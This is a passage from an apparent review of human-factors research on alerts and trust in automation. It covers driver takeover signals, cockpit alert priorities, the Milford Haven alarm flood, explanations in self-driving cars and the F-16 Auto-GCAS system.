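Drivers began to steer nearly 0.4 seconds sooner with both signals than with the icon alone, a difference of about 10 metres at that speed. *Multimodal Takeover Requests for Drivers with Hearing Loss* also cites an experiment on all seven combinations of sight, sound and touch, in which people responded fastest to all three together. One likely reason is that a person who misses one signal may still notice another.

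None of the 40 drivers reported hearing loss. Half wore earplugs and headphones that played white noise, and their results did not reliably differ from the others'. None of the alerts used sound, so there was little reason to expect a difference. Deaf drivers may also have learned to rely more on their eyes, an adaptation that earplugs cannot reproduce.

The experiment also shows that the effect of an alert's content depends on the signal that carries it. Drivers reacted faster to bare alerts, as described earlier, only when the alert included vibration. With icons alone, the content made no reliable difference. When seat vibration alone indicated which way to steer, drivers took 2.94 seconds to begin steering, probably because they had to decode an unfamiliar pattern. Vibration may work well for making drivers look up but poorly for giving them directions, at least until they have practised.

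With the icon and vibration together, drivers reacted fastest to the bare alert but also drove most abruptly. Their peak acceleration averaged 9.1 m/s², compared with 7.6 m/s² when the alert showed where a nearby car was. If there is time, the gentler manoeuvre is probably worth the slower reaction.

Designers can also make a signal sound as urgent as the event it announces. The psychologist Judy Edworthy and her colleagues found in the early 1990s that people judge a warning sound more urgent when its pulses are faster and its pitch is higher. If a car uses its most urgent sound for low washer fluid, the driver cannot tell by ear when something serious happens. Gundappa and colleagues cite studies in which people found alerts more annoying as designers added more types of signal, especially vibration, so it makes sense to save the full combination for emergencies.

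### How a cockpit ranks its alerts

An airliner can detect hundreds of faults, and several may occur together. Until 2010, the US rule on cockpit alerts prescribed separate coloured lights and had not changed since 1977. The FAA replaced it because newer systems could combine text, sound and vibration.

The current rule, 14 CFR 25.1322 (reproduced in FAA, 2022), ranks alerts by how soon the crew must know about a problem and how soon they must act.

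| Class | When the crew must know | When the crew must act | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Immediately | Immediately | Red |
| Caution | Immediately | Later | Amber or yellow |
| Advisory | Not necessarily at once | Later, if at all | Any except red or green |

Warnings and cautions must get the crew's attention through at least two senses. When several occur together, the system must rank them within each class if necessary.

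The ranking depends on urgency rather than how serious the fault could become. A slow fuel leak could end in disaster, but the crew may have many minutes to deal with it. A less serious problem close to the ground may need a response within seconds.

Human-factors guidance from the U.S. Department of Transportation (2013) recommends one distinctive tone for all master warnings and another for all master cautions. Pilots then have only two sounds to learn, and they read a text message to find out what is wrong. The message gives the system, the location and the condition, so "FUEL L LOW" would mean that the left tank is low on fuel. The text helps the crew find the right checklist, which contains the instructions. This works for faults that leave time to read, but the most urgent warnings, such as "Pull up", are spoken instructions.

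The best way to avoid competition between alerts is to have fewer of them. When the FAA proposed the new rule in 2009, it said that events the crew do not need to know about should not trigger an alert.

Other alerts matter but can be delayed. During take-off, airliners typically hold back many cautions from about 80 knots until they have climbed to a safe height. Stopping at high speed can be more dangerous than continuing with a minor fault, and a caution could startle the crew into stopping. The system shows the caution once the crew have time to deal with it.

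### Three alerts at once

Suppose an airliner is descending towards rising ground at night. A fuel pump fails. A second later, the collision avoidance system tells the crew to descend to avoid another aircraft. A second after that, the terrain warning system detects a hill ahead and tells them to pull up.

| Alert | Class | What the crew get now | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel pump failure | Caution | Amber text | They deal with it once the aircraft is safe |
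| "Descend, descend" | Warning | The other aircraft on the traffic display, but no instruction | The system can give instructions again after the terrain warning ends |
| "Pull up" | Warning | A spoken instruction and a red light | They climb immediately |

The caution ranks last because it can wait. The terrain warning and the collision avoidance instruction both need an immediate response, but they call for opposite manoeuvres. Designers give the terrain warning priority because the other aircraft, unlike the hill, may turn or climb out of the way. The collision avoidance system stops giving instructions while the terrain warning is active, so the pilots do not have to choose between them.

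If the system instead announced each problem in order of arrival and spent 3 seconds on each, "Pull up" would begin 4 seconds late. At 250 knots, the aircraft would cover more than 500 metres in that time.

Designers have to foresee these conflicts and settle them in advance. Under the U.S. Department of Transportation guidance, manufacturers may have to demonstrate any likely combination of simultaneous alerts. Both the software and the crew could still be unprepared for an unlikely combination.

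### The alarm flood at Milford Haven

Ranking alerts does not reduce their number. On 24 July 1994, lightning disrupted a Texaco oil refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. About five hours later, an explosion injured 26 people. According to a 1997 report by the Health and Safety Executive, the UK safety regulator, two operators had to deal with 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the explosion.

That is about one alarm every 2.4 seconds. In the simulated chemical plant described earlier, people took about 8 seconds to check an alarm. At that rate, one person would have needed nearly 37 minutes to check all 275. The priority labels helped little because designers had marked most of the refinery's alarms as high priority.

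The underlying problem was simpler than the alarms suggested. A valve was shut although the control system showed it as open, so liquid was flowing into a vessel but not out of it. The liquid eventually overflowed into the flare system, which burns off waste gas. A pipe there broke and released about 20 tonnes of flammable hydrocarbons.

The investigators found that the control-room displays gave no useful overview of the process. They recommended displays that could include a summary of how much material was entering and leaving. This could have shown the operators that liquid was building up, while the alarms indicated its effects one by one. The operators would have had hours to use the summary. In this accident, a good view of the whole system would probably have helped more than any single alert.

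Two widely used guides now set targets for the number of alarms. EEMUA 191 comes from a British association of industrial companies, and ISA-18.2 is an American standard.

| Situation | Target or limit for each operator |
|---|---|
| Normal operation | About one alarm every 10 minutes is acceptable; more than one a minute is very likely unacceptable (EEMUA 191) |
| First 10 minutes after a major upset | Fewer than 10 alarms should be manageable; more than 100 is excessive (EEMUA 191) |
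| Alarm flood | Begins when there are more than 10 alarms in 10 minutes and ends when there are fewer than 5 (ISA-18.2) |
| Priorities | About 80% low, 15% medium and 5% high (ISA-18.2) |

The Milford Haven operators faced about 250 alarms per 10 minutes, 25 times the rate at which a flood begins.

Engineers can reduce a flood of alarms by removing those that require no action and grouping those that have the same cause. If a pump stops, for example, the flow and pressure beyond it fall and a tank may overheat. The operator could get one alarm for the pump instead of four. But grouping may hide a second fault. If a pipe has also burst, the pressure will be low for two reasons, and the software may attribute the drop only to the pump. So operators need a way to see alarms the system has grouped or held back.

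### One person, several robots

A person who supervises several vehicles can get many alerts at once even if each vehicle rarely needs help. *Show Me What’s Wrong* (Bahodi, van Berkel and colleagues, 2024) describes a model by Olsen and Wood that estimates how many robots one person can manage by comparing how long a robot can work alone with how long the person takes to help it.

Suppose each robot can work alone for 50 seconds and then needs 10 seconds of attention. One person could look after (50 + 10) / 10 = 6 robots. But if the person also needs 10 seconds to notice which robot needs help and understand its situation, each robot takes up 20 seconds of the person's time, and the number falls to (50 + 20) / 20 = 3.5. When Cummings and colleagues added waiting times of this kind to the model, the number of vehicles an operator could manage dropped by 36% to 67%. An alert can recover some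 of that loss by showing the person where to look.

Bahodi and colleagues tested this with 21 people, mostly students, who watched three or six simulated robots follow routes on a map. Every 5 seconds, a robot began to drift off its route. Unless the participant redirected it within 6 seconds, it either corrected itself or stopped. In some sessions, an orange warning appeared beside the robot's name in a list. In the others, participants had to spot the drift on the map.

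With six robots, participants responded about 2 seconds faster when they had warnings, and the median number of robots that stopped was zero, compared with two without warnings. With three robots, the warnings saved only about 1 second and did not reliably reduce the number of stops. Problems occurred equally often with three robots and six, so the warnings probably helped more with six because participants had more places to search.

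The robots went wrong 12 times a minute, which would count as a severe alarm flood in a refinery. Participants could cope because every problem was the same and took only a few clicks to fix, the warnings were always correct, and each session lasted only 2.5 minutes. A limit on the number of alerts therefore applies only to the kind of work it was set for. If each alert takes 5 minutes to resolve, one every 10 minutes takes up half of the operator's time.

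When two vehicles need help at once, the order in which the operator helps them can matter as much as how many need help. Suppose vehicle A will be in danger in 40 seconds and takes 15 seconds to help, while vehicle B will be in danger in 25 seconds and takes 20 seconds to help. If the operator helps A first, help for B finishes after 35 seconds, which is 10 seconds too late. Helping B first gets both done in time, with 5 seconds to spare for A. Both alerts would be warnings under the aviation scheme, so the operator's screen should also rank them by how soon help must start.

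### Removing an alert made people step in more

Bogg and Birrell (2026), in *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, asked 24 people to monitor between three and nine automated vehicles on one large screen. The participants watched a video from each vehicle and had to call another operator if one got stuck. A timer showed how long a vehicle had been stationary, and a short message gave the reason, such as "Stopped At Traffic Lights". The coloured border around each video had three states:

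- Green meant that the vehicle was moving.
- Amber usually appeared after it had been stationary for 10 seconds, and meant that it would probably move again by itself.
- Red meant that it might be stuck.

In each of the four sessions, the researchers removed the amber alert from one long stop. They expected people to miss more vehicles that needed help. Instead, people became more likely to intervene, both when the vehicle needed help and when it did not.

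Bogg and Birrell suggest that people feel pressure to act when a vehicle stands still, and that the amber border reassured them that the vehicle had detected the situation. The meanings of the colours support this explanation. The researchers called amber an alert, but they had told participants it meant the stop was probably temporary. Without the amber alert, the border apparently stayed green, which was supposed to mean the vehicle was moving. Participants could see that it wasn't, so they had good reason to suspect a fault.

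The result therefore does not show that supervisors generally do better without alerts. The experiment was also a small test of the effect, because each person was shown only four stops without the amber border, always at the end of a vehicle's video.

The written messages seemed to matter more than the colours. Participants intervened 92% of the time when a vehicle sent a request for help and left it alone 94% of the time when it did not. More than half of their unnecessary interventions happened while passengers were getting in or out. These stops lasted 45 seconds on average, and participants could not see whether the passengers were making progress. Some participants asked for a camera inside the vehicle or for updated messages.

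Bogg and Birrell recommend that a vehicle confirm when all is well and send no message when it is unsure. That might work for someone already watching the vehicle and expecting a message, but a person looking at one of nine videos could easily overlook a missing message on another. Silence could also mean a lost radio link, so it would be ambiguous, as it was with the stall warning on Air France flight 447. A message such as "Stopped, reason unknown" would avoid both problems.

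## How do alerts and explanations affect trust?

In Bogg and Birrell's experiment, an amber border seems to have reassured people that a stationary vehicle was working properly. That reassurance helps if the vehicle is working, but it can stop people from stepping in if the vehicle is stuck. A display that raises trust can therefore make supervision better or worse.

### Trust that matches performance

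Lee and See's 2004 paper on trust in automation defines trust as a person's attitude that a system will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could come to harm. *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust* (Taylor, Wang and Jeon, 2023) applies this definition to drivers of automated cars.

Trust is an attitude, and people's behaviour doesn't always reflect it. A tired driver may let a car drive itself without trusting it much, and a driver who trusts the car completely may still prefer to drive.

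Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*, by Sadler, Battiste and colleagues, summarizes Lee and See's account of poorly calibrated trust. Over-trust leads to misuse, in which people rely on a system for things it cannot do. Under-trust leads to disuse, in which they reject good help.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car handles 99 of every 100 difficult situations in daylight but only 80 when the sun is low. A driver who takes over handles 95 in either light. The table shows the failures per 100 situations of each kind.

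| What the driver does | Failures in daylight | Failures in low sun | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes over | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Always leaves it to the car | 1 | 20 | 21 |
| Leaves it to the car in daylight, takes over in low sun | 1 | 5 | 6 |

If a driver always takes over from the car, a new display that persuades them to leave everything to the car would more than double failures, while one that raises their trust only in daylight would cut failures from 10 to 6. A trust questionnaire would probably score the first display higher.

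### From trust to action

*A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance* (Jeevanandam and Jain, 2025) studied how closely drivers' use of automation follows their trust in it. Sixteen people drove a simulated car through a town with construction zones and could switch the automation on or off. At some junctions, the simulation paused while they rated their trust, their mental workload and the risk of an accident. The automation could complete the route without a mistake, but the drivers did not know that.

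The researchers fitted a separate model to each driver. It updates trust every second:

Next trust = *a* × current trust + *b* × *d* + *c*

Here *d* is 1 in a construction zone and 0 elsewhere. A value of *a* close to 1 means that trust changes slowly, *b* is the effect of the construction zone, and *c* is a constant. Similar equations describe perceived risk and workload. The model predicts that the driver will use the automation if trust or workload is above a personal threshold, or if perceived risk is below a personal threshold.

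With invented values of 0.98 for *a*, −0.01 for *b* and 0.015 for *c*, and trust measured from 0 to 1, trust settles at 0.75 on ordinary roads. In a construction zone, it drops only to 0.71 after 4 seconds and takes about 18 seconds to fall below 0.6. The real drivers' values of *a* for trust were also close to 1. If the model is right, a driver with 4 seconds to answer an alert has to rely on trust built up earlier.

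In nine of the 16 fitted models, trust helped determine when the driver switched the automation on or off. In three, only perceived risk did, and in the other four no threshold applied. The models are rough. When the researchers fitted seven of them to the first half of the drive and tested them on the second, four correctly predicted the driver's use of automation more than 80% of the time, but the worst was right only 36% of the time.

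Trust ratings can mislead because people differ in how much trust they need before they use automation. A driver with a trust level of 0.6 and a threshold of 0.7 leaves the automation off, while another with a trust level of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.4 switches it on.

### What the car is doing, and why

A car can tell its driver what it is doing ("Braking"), why ("Child on the road"), or both. Koo and colleagues compared these messages in a partly self-driving car in 2015. According to *How Should Automated Vehicles Communicate Critical Situations?* (Colley, Krauß and colleagues, 2021), drivers trusted the car most when it gave the reason, but drove most safely when it gave both messages. Taylor and colleagues add that drivers accepted the car least when it told them only what it was doing, and that other results show that the combined message is more annoying than either part alone.

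A designer who measured only trust or annoyance would therefore have rejected the safest message. Koo and colleagues also thought the combined message could overload drivers. Colley and colleagues consider this less of a problem in a fully automated car, because its passengers don't have to drive.

### The same driving seemed better with a display

Colley and colleagues tested such passengers in virtual reality. Twenty people took five rides of about 3 minutes each, during which a child, a blind person and a dog crossed the road unexpectedly. On one ride, the car braked without explanation. On the others, it had one of four displays:

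- a warning triangle and a short text, such as "Vehicle brakes, child on street", on a small part of the windscreen;
- the same kind of text beside a turquoise outline around the child, person or dog;
- a strip of lights below the windows that flashed in the direction of the hazard;
- colours on surrounding objects that showed how much priority the software gave each one, with text for the hazard.

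The car drove in exactly the same way every time. Higher ratings are better in the table.

| Rating | No display | Four displays |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | 3.80 | 5.41 to 5.69 |
| Feeling of safety | 4.34 | 5.76 to 6.21 |
| The car's intelligence | 4.34 | 5.88 to 6.04 |
| The developers' good intentions | 3.30 | 4.40 to 4.62 |
| How well the car controlled its speed | 4.05 | 4.60 to 5.00 |

Any display raised trust, and the type made little difference. The coloured priorities came closest to showing the car's computation, but people trusted the car no more with them than with the triangle and text. They also reported more mental workload with the coloured priorities (6.80 out of 20, compared with 3.85) and ranked them last among the four displays. In a separate online study that the researchers cite, showing passengers the objects a car had detected did not significantly change their trust.

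People rated the car's speed control clearly higher with the triangle and with the outline, although the driving had not changed. Participants knew which ride had no display, so some may have rated the car lower for lacking a feature. One called that ride bad because a self-driving car should provide information.

The extra trust was deserved here because the car detected every hazard. The experiment did not test whether the displays would have lowered trust in a car that missed some.

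The car recognized critical situations from 17 metres away. People estimated this distance at 4.5 metres on average without a display and between 7.1 and 9.5 metres with one. The displays therefore seem to have made people's beliefs more accurate, although the improvement with the strip of lights was not statistically significant. These estimates are better evidence of calibration than the higher trust ratings because they can be compared with a correct answer.

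Explanations can also protect trust after a malfunction. Colley and colleagues cite an experiment by Kraus and colleagues in which a highly transparent system prevented the loss of trust that can follow one. Preserving trust is useful if the malfunction was a harmless exception, but people should trust the system less if it is likely to malfunction again.

### When detail exposes mistakes

*A Transparency Paradox?* (Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2024) tested explanations that revealed a car's mistakes. Thirty-nine people took three rides of about 4 minutes through a virtual city. A voice announced objects ahead and explained the car's actions, and the passengers could not take control.

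- On one ride, the explanations were vague. A pedestrian was a "road user", a bicycle or car was a "vehicle", and a traffic light was a "traffic sign" of no stated colour. The words were too general to reveal whether the car had identified something wrongly.
- On another ride, the explanations were specific and 1 of 22 was wrong, for example by calling a car a van.
- On the third ride, the explanations were specific and 12 of 24 were wrong. One described a pedestrian as a cyclist, and another described a green light as switched off.

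The researchers added the mistakes to the explanations without changing how the car drove, so the car obeyed the rules and avoided collisions on every ride. The first three rows of the table are ratings out of 7. The last row is the average number of times passengers pressed a button to report feeling confused, anxious or unsafe.

| Measure | Vague | Specific, 5% wrong | Specific, 50% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
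| Feeling of safety | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
| Anxiety | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
| Wish to take over | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |
| Button presses | 2.26 | 1.64 | 4.90 |

Passengers felt less safe and more anxious when specific explanations were often wrong than when they were nearly always right. With the often-wrong explanations, passengers wanted to take over significantly more than with vague explanations, but not significantly more than with specific explanations that were nearly always right. The ratings therefore do not establish that more mistakes made people want to take over, although seven passengers mentioned wanting to on the ride with many mistakes and two did on the ride with few.

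The paper's abstract also reports that vague explanations made passengers feel less safe, but the averages for vague and mostly correct explanations were almost identical and did not differ significantly.

Some passengers found the vague wording reassuring because it hid mistakes. One felt that the car understood its surroundings better when it used general words, because those words were correct. On the ride with many mistakes, another passenger wanted to look at the buildings but kept watching the road to check that the car was making the right decisions.

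Given the evidence, it was reasonable for these passengers to feel less safe. The mistakes were harmless, but the passengers could not know that, and Omeiza and colleagues point out that similar mistakes could matter in more complex traffic. A cyclist and a pedestrian move differently, so a car that confuses them may predict the wrong path.

Passengers heard about the car's identification errors but could do nothing about them. A remote operator who heard the same explanations might take control, and a developer could improve the software. These details are therefore more useful to operators and developers than to passengers, who may need only a way to stop the car.

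No ride in the experiment combined vague explanations with a known high error rate. Vague explanations would hide most of the mistakes, so passengers would probably have felt about equally safe no matter how badly the car identified things. With specific explanations, their feeling of safety fell by about 1 point when the error rate rose. Specific explanations made some rides less comfortable, but they let passengers judge how well the car perceived its surroundings.

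### Speaking later, or not at all

A car can also keep passengers comfortable by giving fewer spoken alerts. In *When 2Talk*, Hamid, Li and Liang (2026) gave 41 people rides in a virtual self-driving car with two kinds of voice assistant. One reported every event immediately. The other followed a fixed plan based on the event's importance and what the passenger was doing. For example, it stayed silent about a pedestrian crossing if the passenger was watching the road, and waited 20 seconds before telling someone watching a video that the drop-off point was blocked.

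People rated the selective assistant as less interruptive (2.14 out of 7, compared with 3.71). Their trust in its decisions about when to speak was almost the same (4.96 and 4.95). Passengers considered delayed messages more appropriate than immediate ones and about as useful, but nobody had to act on the messages. Delay would be far more harmful if the passenger had to take over.

In the experiment by Omeiza and colleagues, seven passengers also complained about the timing of explanations on the ride where the explanations were vague. One wanted to hear the reason a few metres before the car stopped.

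When the car stayed silent, some people saw no need for a message about something obvious, while others wanted proof that the car had noticed it. One passenger told Hamid and colleagues that silence "removes useful evidence that the system detected the event."

The more people trusted automated vehicles before the experiment, the higher they rated their trust in the selective assistant relative to the talkative one (r = 0.72). People therefore reacted differently to the two assistants, even though the average ratings were equal. If trusting people want fewer messages, a car that follows its passengers' preferences will give the fewest messages to the people who may already trust it too much.

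### Right request, wrong information

Taylor and colleagues studied drivers who could act on what they heard. In a simulator, 30 people used a Level 3 car that sometimes asked them to take over, for example because of fog or construction. A small robot in the car spoke the requests. It gave half of the drivers only accurate information, while one in three pieces of information it gave the other half was wrong.

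On the first drive, the robot gave all its reasons at once. On the second, a different robot gave a short message and added reasons only if the driver asked, which nine drivers never did.

Drivers who got wrong information noticed, rating the system's accuracy at 4.87 out of 7, compared with 5.73 in the other group. The two groups' scores on a 12-question trust scale did not differ significantly, but drivers with wrong information took significantly longer to take over after the spoken request ended (2.45 seconds, compared with 1.54 seconds).

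The slower drivers may have been checking the road before acting, which is sensible after a run of errors. But the delay used up 0.9 seconds of the time budget, and a car at 120 km/h travels 30 metres in that time.

Wrong information also made drivers refuse more takeover requests, but only on the second drive, when reasons were available on demand. Taylor and colleagues conclude that full explanations had led drivers to trust an unreliable system too much. The evidence for this is weak because every driver had the full explanations first, so by the second drive, those in the less accurate group had heard more mistakes and had more reason to refuse. Drivers also refused only nine of the 240 requests in the whole experiment.

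Refusing was not necessarily the right response either. A takeover can be necessary even when the robot's explanation for it is wrong, so a driver with calibrated trust might doubt the explanation and still take over.

Older studies also disagree about how transparency affects performance when a system is unreliable. Taylor and colleagues describe a target-recognition experiment by Entin and Entin in which more transparency gave the best performance with a reliable assistant and the worst with an unreliable one. But Seong and Bisantz found that transparency reduced the harm an unreliable system did to performance.

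### Pilots who checked less

Sadler and colleagues tested explanations on people with professional experience of the decision. Twelve airline pilots played ground operators who had to find somewhere to land for aircraft that could not use their planned airports. Each pilot worked through six time-pressured scenarios with six aircraft in each. A NASA tool, the Autonomous Constrained Flight Planner, recommended an airport and runway for each aircraft, with one of three levels of explanation:

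- the recommendation and basic facts, such as the runway's length;
- the same, plus the chance of landing successfully at the first attempt;
- all of that, plus the reasons for the estimate.

At every level, pilots could open weather reports and airport charts to check the recommendation. They could also ask the planner about other airports. The best option had an 80% to 100% chance of success for half of the aircraft (low risk) and a 40% to 65% chance for the rest (high risk).

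Pilots trusted the planner most when they saw its reasons and least when they saw only the recommendation. They checked the underlying information more than 60% of the time when they saw only the recommendation, compared with 28% to 44% of the time with either fuller version. The table shows how often they looked into other airports.

| Aircraft | Recommendation only | With chance of success | With reasons as well |
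|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 74% | 38% | 37% |
| High risk | 73% | 76% | 78% |

The estimated chance of success seems to have caused the change, since adding the reasons made almost no further difference to how much pilots checked.

Pilots accepted between 73% and 95% of recommendations, depending on the level of explanation and the risk. Agreement rose with more explanation, according to the paper's abstract, but that effect was not statistically significant. Pilots agreed significantly less often when the risk was high.

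The pilots never received poor advice, so the experiment cannot show whether they would have been right to agree with it. Every recommendation was the best available by the planner's calculations, even when the chance of success was only 55%. By that standard, pilots who accepted recommendations without checking them lost nothing and saved time for the other aircraft.

The result could have been different if the advice had been poor. For low-risk aircraft, pilots checked about 63% of recommendations without an explanation and about 31% with one. At those rates, if the planner had rated 100 bad recommendations as low risk and every check had revealed the fault, pilots would have missed about 37 without an explanation and 69 with one. Pilots might check bad advice more often if it looked odd, but the fuller display in the earlier drone experiment did not help people reject more wrong advice.

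Showing the chance of success may also lead pilots to check the wrong recommendations. It describes how risky a landing would be, not how likely the planner is to be wrong. If the planner used an old weather report, it might give a 95% chance of success for a runway that a storm had since reached. Pilots would be least likely to look for alternatives then, because the landing seemed safe. In the experiment, they kept looking for alternatives to the high-risk landings, even though the planner had already found the best option.

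### Measuring calibration instead of comfort

A person can trust a system the right amount on average but the wrong amount in each situation. In the example with low sun, the car handles 99% of situations in daylight and 80% in low sun, or 89.5% on average. A driver who expects it to handle 90% in any light is off by only 0.5 percentage points on average, but under-trusts it by 9 points in daylight and over-trusts it by 10 in low sun.

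To measure calibration, researchers therefore need a system whose performance varies, and they need to compare people's responses with that performance.

| Measure | What it shows by itself | What it needs to show calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings of trust, safety or anxiety | Comfort or attitude | Ratings of the same display when the system performs well and badly |
| Wish to take over | Discomfort with leaving the system in charge | Separate ratings for when a takeover is needed and when it is not |
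| Accepting advice or taking over on request | Compliance | Separate rates for correct and incorrect advice or requests |
| Checking | Caution | Separate rates for correct and incorrect advice |
| Estimates of what the system can do | Belief | A correct answer |

By these standards, Colley and colleagues measured one aspect of calibration with their question about detection distance, but their trust ratings measured comfort. Omeiza and colleagues' ratings came closer to measuring calibration because the study varied the error rate, but the errors never affected the driving. Taylor and colleagues varied accuracy and recorded behaviour, but did not separate necessary takeover requests from unnecessary ones. NASA's planner and the assistant in Hamid and colleagues' experiment gave people no bad performance to detect.

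The most useful measures for a supervisor are how often they step in when the system needs help and how often they leave it alone when it does not. A display that raised the first rate without lowering the second would be an improvement, even if people reported trusting the vehicles less.

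## When should the machine act instead of warning?

A supervisor with well-calibrated trust can still respond too late. If the time budget is shorter than a person's response time, only the machine can prevent the event. But response times vary, so most time budgets are long enough for only some people.

With Hansman's distribution of drivers' response times, a designer can work out when a car should brake by itself. An automatic brake does not have to wait for the driver, but braking for no reason does more harm than a false alarm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a collision costs 1,000 units, unnecessary braking costs 20 and a false alarm costs 1, and that automatic braking prevents 95% of collisions. If *p* is the probability that the danger is real and *r* is the share of drivers who respond in time, braking is better than only warning when:

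*p* × (0.95 − *r*) × 1,000 > (1 − *p*) × (20 − 1)

The left side is the benefit of preventing more collisions, and the right side is the extra harm from acting when nothing is wrong.

| Time left for the driver to respond | Drivers who respond in time | Brake automatically if the danger is more likely than |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 95% | Never: a warning works as well |
| 2 seconds | 78% | 10% |
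| 1 second | 26% | 3% |

The case for automatic action gets gradually stronger as time runs out. A car can also do both. It can warn the driver with 3 seconds left, then brake later, when it has better evidence, if the driver has not responded.

### Pilots who cannot respond

Some people cannot respond to any warning. In a hard turn, blood drains from a fighter pilot's head and the pilot may pass out. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025) reports that pilots are unconscious for an average of 12 seconds and take another 15 to recover. A disoriented pilot may be awake but believe a diving aircraft is flying level. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, 75% of F-16 pilot deaths happen when an undamaged aircraft hits the ground.

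The US Air Force tried terrain warnings before automatic recovery. Niedober, Ho and colleagues, in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*, credit these warnings with significantly reducing crashes into terrain in aviation generally. But they also cite a 2005–06 study for the Defense Department, which found that the crash rate in fighters had not changed despite numerous warning systems. The study was a business case for automatic recovery, so it was not neutral, but warnings are harder to design for fighters, which often fly low and fast on purpose. A warning early enough for a pilot who responds slowly would sound during a lot of normal flying.

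The Air Force, NASA and Lockheed Martin spent about three decades developing the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS), which entered service on F-16s in 2014. It works in five steps:

1. The navigation system locates the aircraft on a digital map of the terrain.
2. The computer projects the aircraft's path, using a model of how the aircraft would fly an emergency recovery.
3. It builds a profile of the ground ahead, based on the aircraft's position and current manoeuvre.
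4. It compares the path with the profile.
5. If they touch, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at 5 G, with the wings producing five times the lift of level flight. It returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is clear of the ground.

### Why it waits until the last moment

Engineers used to judge whether a recovery was too early by the aircraft's height, but for Auto-GCAS they used time. Test pilots flew towards the ground in various conditions, pulled up at the limit of their comfort, and rated their anxiety. The ratings showed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they meant to. Niedober and colleagues report that a recovery had to be aggressive and start no more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment it could clear the ground. Pilots would consider anything earlier a nuisance.

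Those 1.5 seconds also have to cover errors in the map, the sensors and the predicted recovery. If the errors need a larger margin, the system has to act earlier than pilots will accept.

The 1.5-second limit is a strong argument against relying on warnings. Even a pilot who is aware of the situation needs at least 2 seconds to begin a proper recovery consistently. A warning that gives the pilot those 2 seconds comes before the limit, so Niedober and colleagues conclude that no useful warning can be free of nuisance alerts.

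A jet diving at 30 degrees and 200 metres per second loses 100 metres of height every second. A 5-G recovery uses about 135 metres of height, not counting what the jet loses while it rolls upright and begins the pull.

| Event | Height above the ground |
|---|---|
| Warning for a pilot who needs 3 seconds | 435 m |
| Warning for a pilot who needs 2 seconds | 335 m |
| Earliest automatic recovery that pilots would accept | 285 m |
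| Last moment for a 5-G recovery | 135 m |

The argument assumes that pilots dislike an early warning as much as an early recovery. They might tolerate a tone that sounds half a second too soon more easily than a sudden 5-G pull. But a warning would still not help an unconscious pilot.

The system's designers ranked their aims in this order: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Avoiding collisions came third because pilots can switch the system off, and probably would if it kept interrupting their missions. The designers expected the system to prevent up to 98% of the kinds of crash that had happened before.

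### What the pilot sees

Before a recovery, two arrowheads called chevrons appear at the sides of the head-up display, a transparent screen in front of the pilot. They move inwards as the danger grows. The chevrons meet when 1.5 seconds remain, and the aircraft then pulls up, according to Koltai, Ho and colleagues in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*.

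The chevrons summarize the calculation by showing the pilot at a glance how close the system is to acting, without displaying the terrain map or the projected path. A pilot who sees them closing can recover before the system acts.

The test pilots disagreed about whether to show the chevrons. Some valued the feedback, while others worried that pilots would use the chevrons to judge how close to the ground they could fly. Pilots who tested the system during development generally wanted the chevrons off by default, and those who tested it for operational use wanted them on. Koltai and colleagues suggest showing the chevrons to only some pilots to find out whether those pilots fly lower. This experiment would measure a drawback of transparency that studies of speed and accuracy miss.

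Pilots can also override the system. The override must require a deliberate action, because an unconscious pilot's hand may still be on the controls. Pilots at one Arizona squadron check that the system is on before every take-off.

### One pilot with the system, one without

On 5 May 2016, a student from that squadron passed out during a training flight. His instructor, in another F-16, called "recover" several times over the radio. Thuloweit reports in *416th FLTS testers meet with Auto GCAS survivor* that the student woke to those calls, was confused for about a second, saw the ground approaching and pulled up. The aircraft had already begun to roll upright by itself.

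In December 2025, a pilot in Taiwan passed out in an F-16 that had no automatic ground collision avoidance system. The jet fell from 20,000 feet to 6,000 before he woke, after repeated calls from another pilot, and he landed safely. NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) describes this incident and the fatal crash of another Taiwanese F-16 in January 2026.

The radio calls were the same kind of alert in both cases. In Taiwan they were enough because the pilot had 14,000 feet in which to wake up. If he had passed out at 10,000 feet and lost the same height, he would have hit the sea before waking up.

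A former instructor warned NOWnews against blaming the January crash on the lack of Auto-GCAS, because the system cannot work if the aircraft's mission computer fails.

### What built trust and what damaged it

*Distrust of Automation* (ASASI, 2021), a set of Air Force slides, describes fierce resistance to Auto-GCAS among pilots. To find out what changed their minds, researchers interviewed 15 test pilots who had flown with it. Koltai and colleagues reported the interviews, and so did *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015).

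The lack of nuisance activations did the most to build pilots' trust. Pilots said the system did not act sooner than they would have. Its recovery also resembled the one they had learned in training, so they could recognize what the aircraft was doing. Experience of successful recoveries and respect for the engineers also helped. Pilots were more willing to trust a new system if another pilot presented it.

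When choosing the highest of ten levels of automation they would accept, 65% of the test pilots picked a system that acts first and tells the pilot afterwards. So did 80% of the 15 engineers whom Niedober and colleagues surveyed. Both groups described a "healthy skepticism" and rated their final trust slightly below what they thought the system deserved.

Rumours damaged trust in the system. Some people had heard that it failed in a crash, but the aircraft involved did not have it. Some pilots believed they had flown with it when they had used a different system with a similar name. Pride was another obstacle. Several pilots said the system would help their colleagues but they did not need it themselves. Some decision-makers still believed that good pilots don't fly into the ground.

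Pilots could also trust the system too much. Three of the 15 test pilots said having the system would change how they flew, and one said he had felt more comfortable flying lower with it. If pilots use the protection to take more risks, some of the safety benefit disappears.

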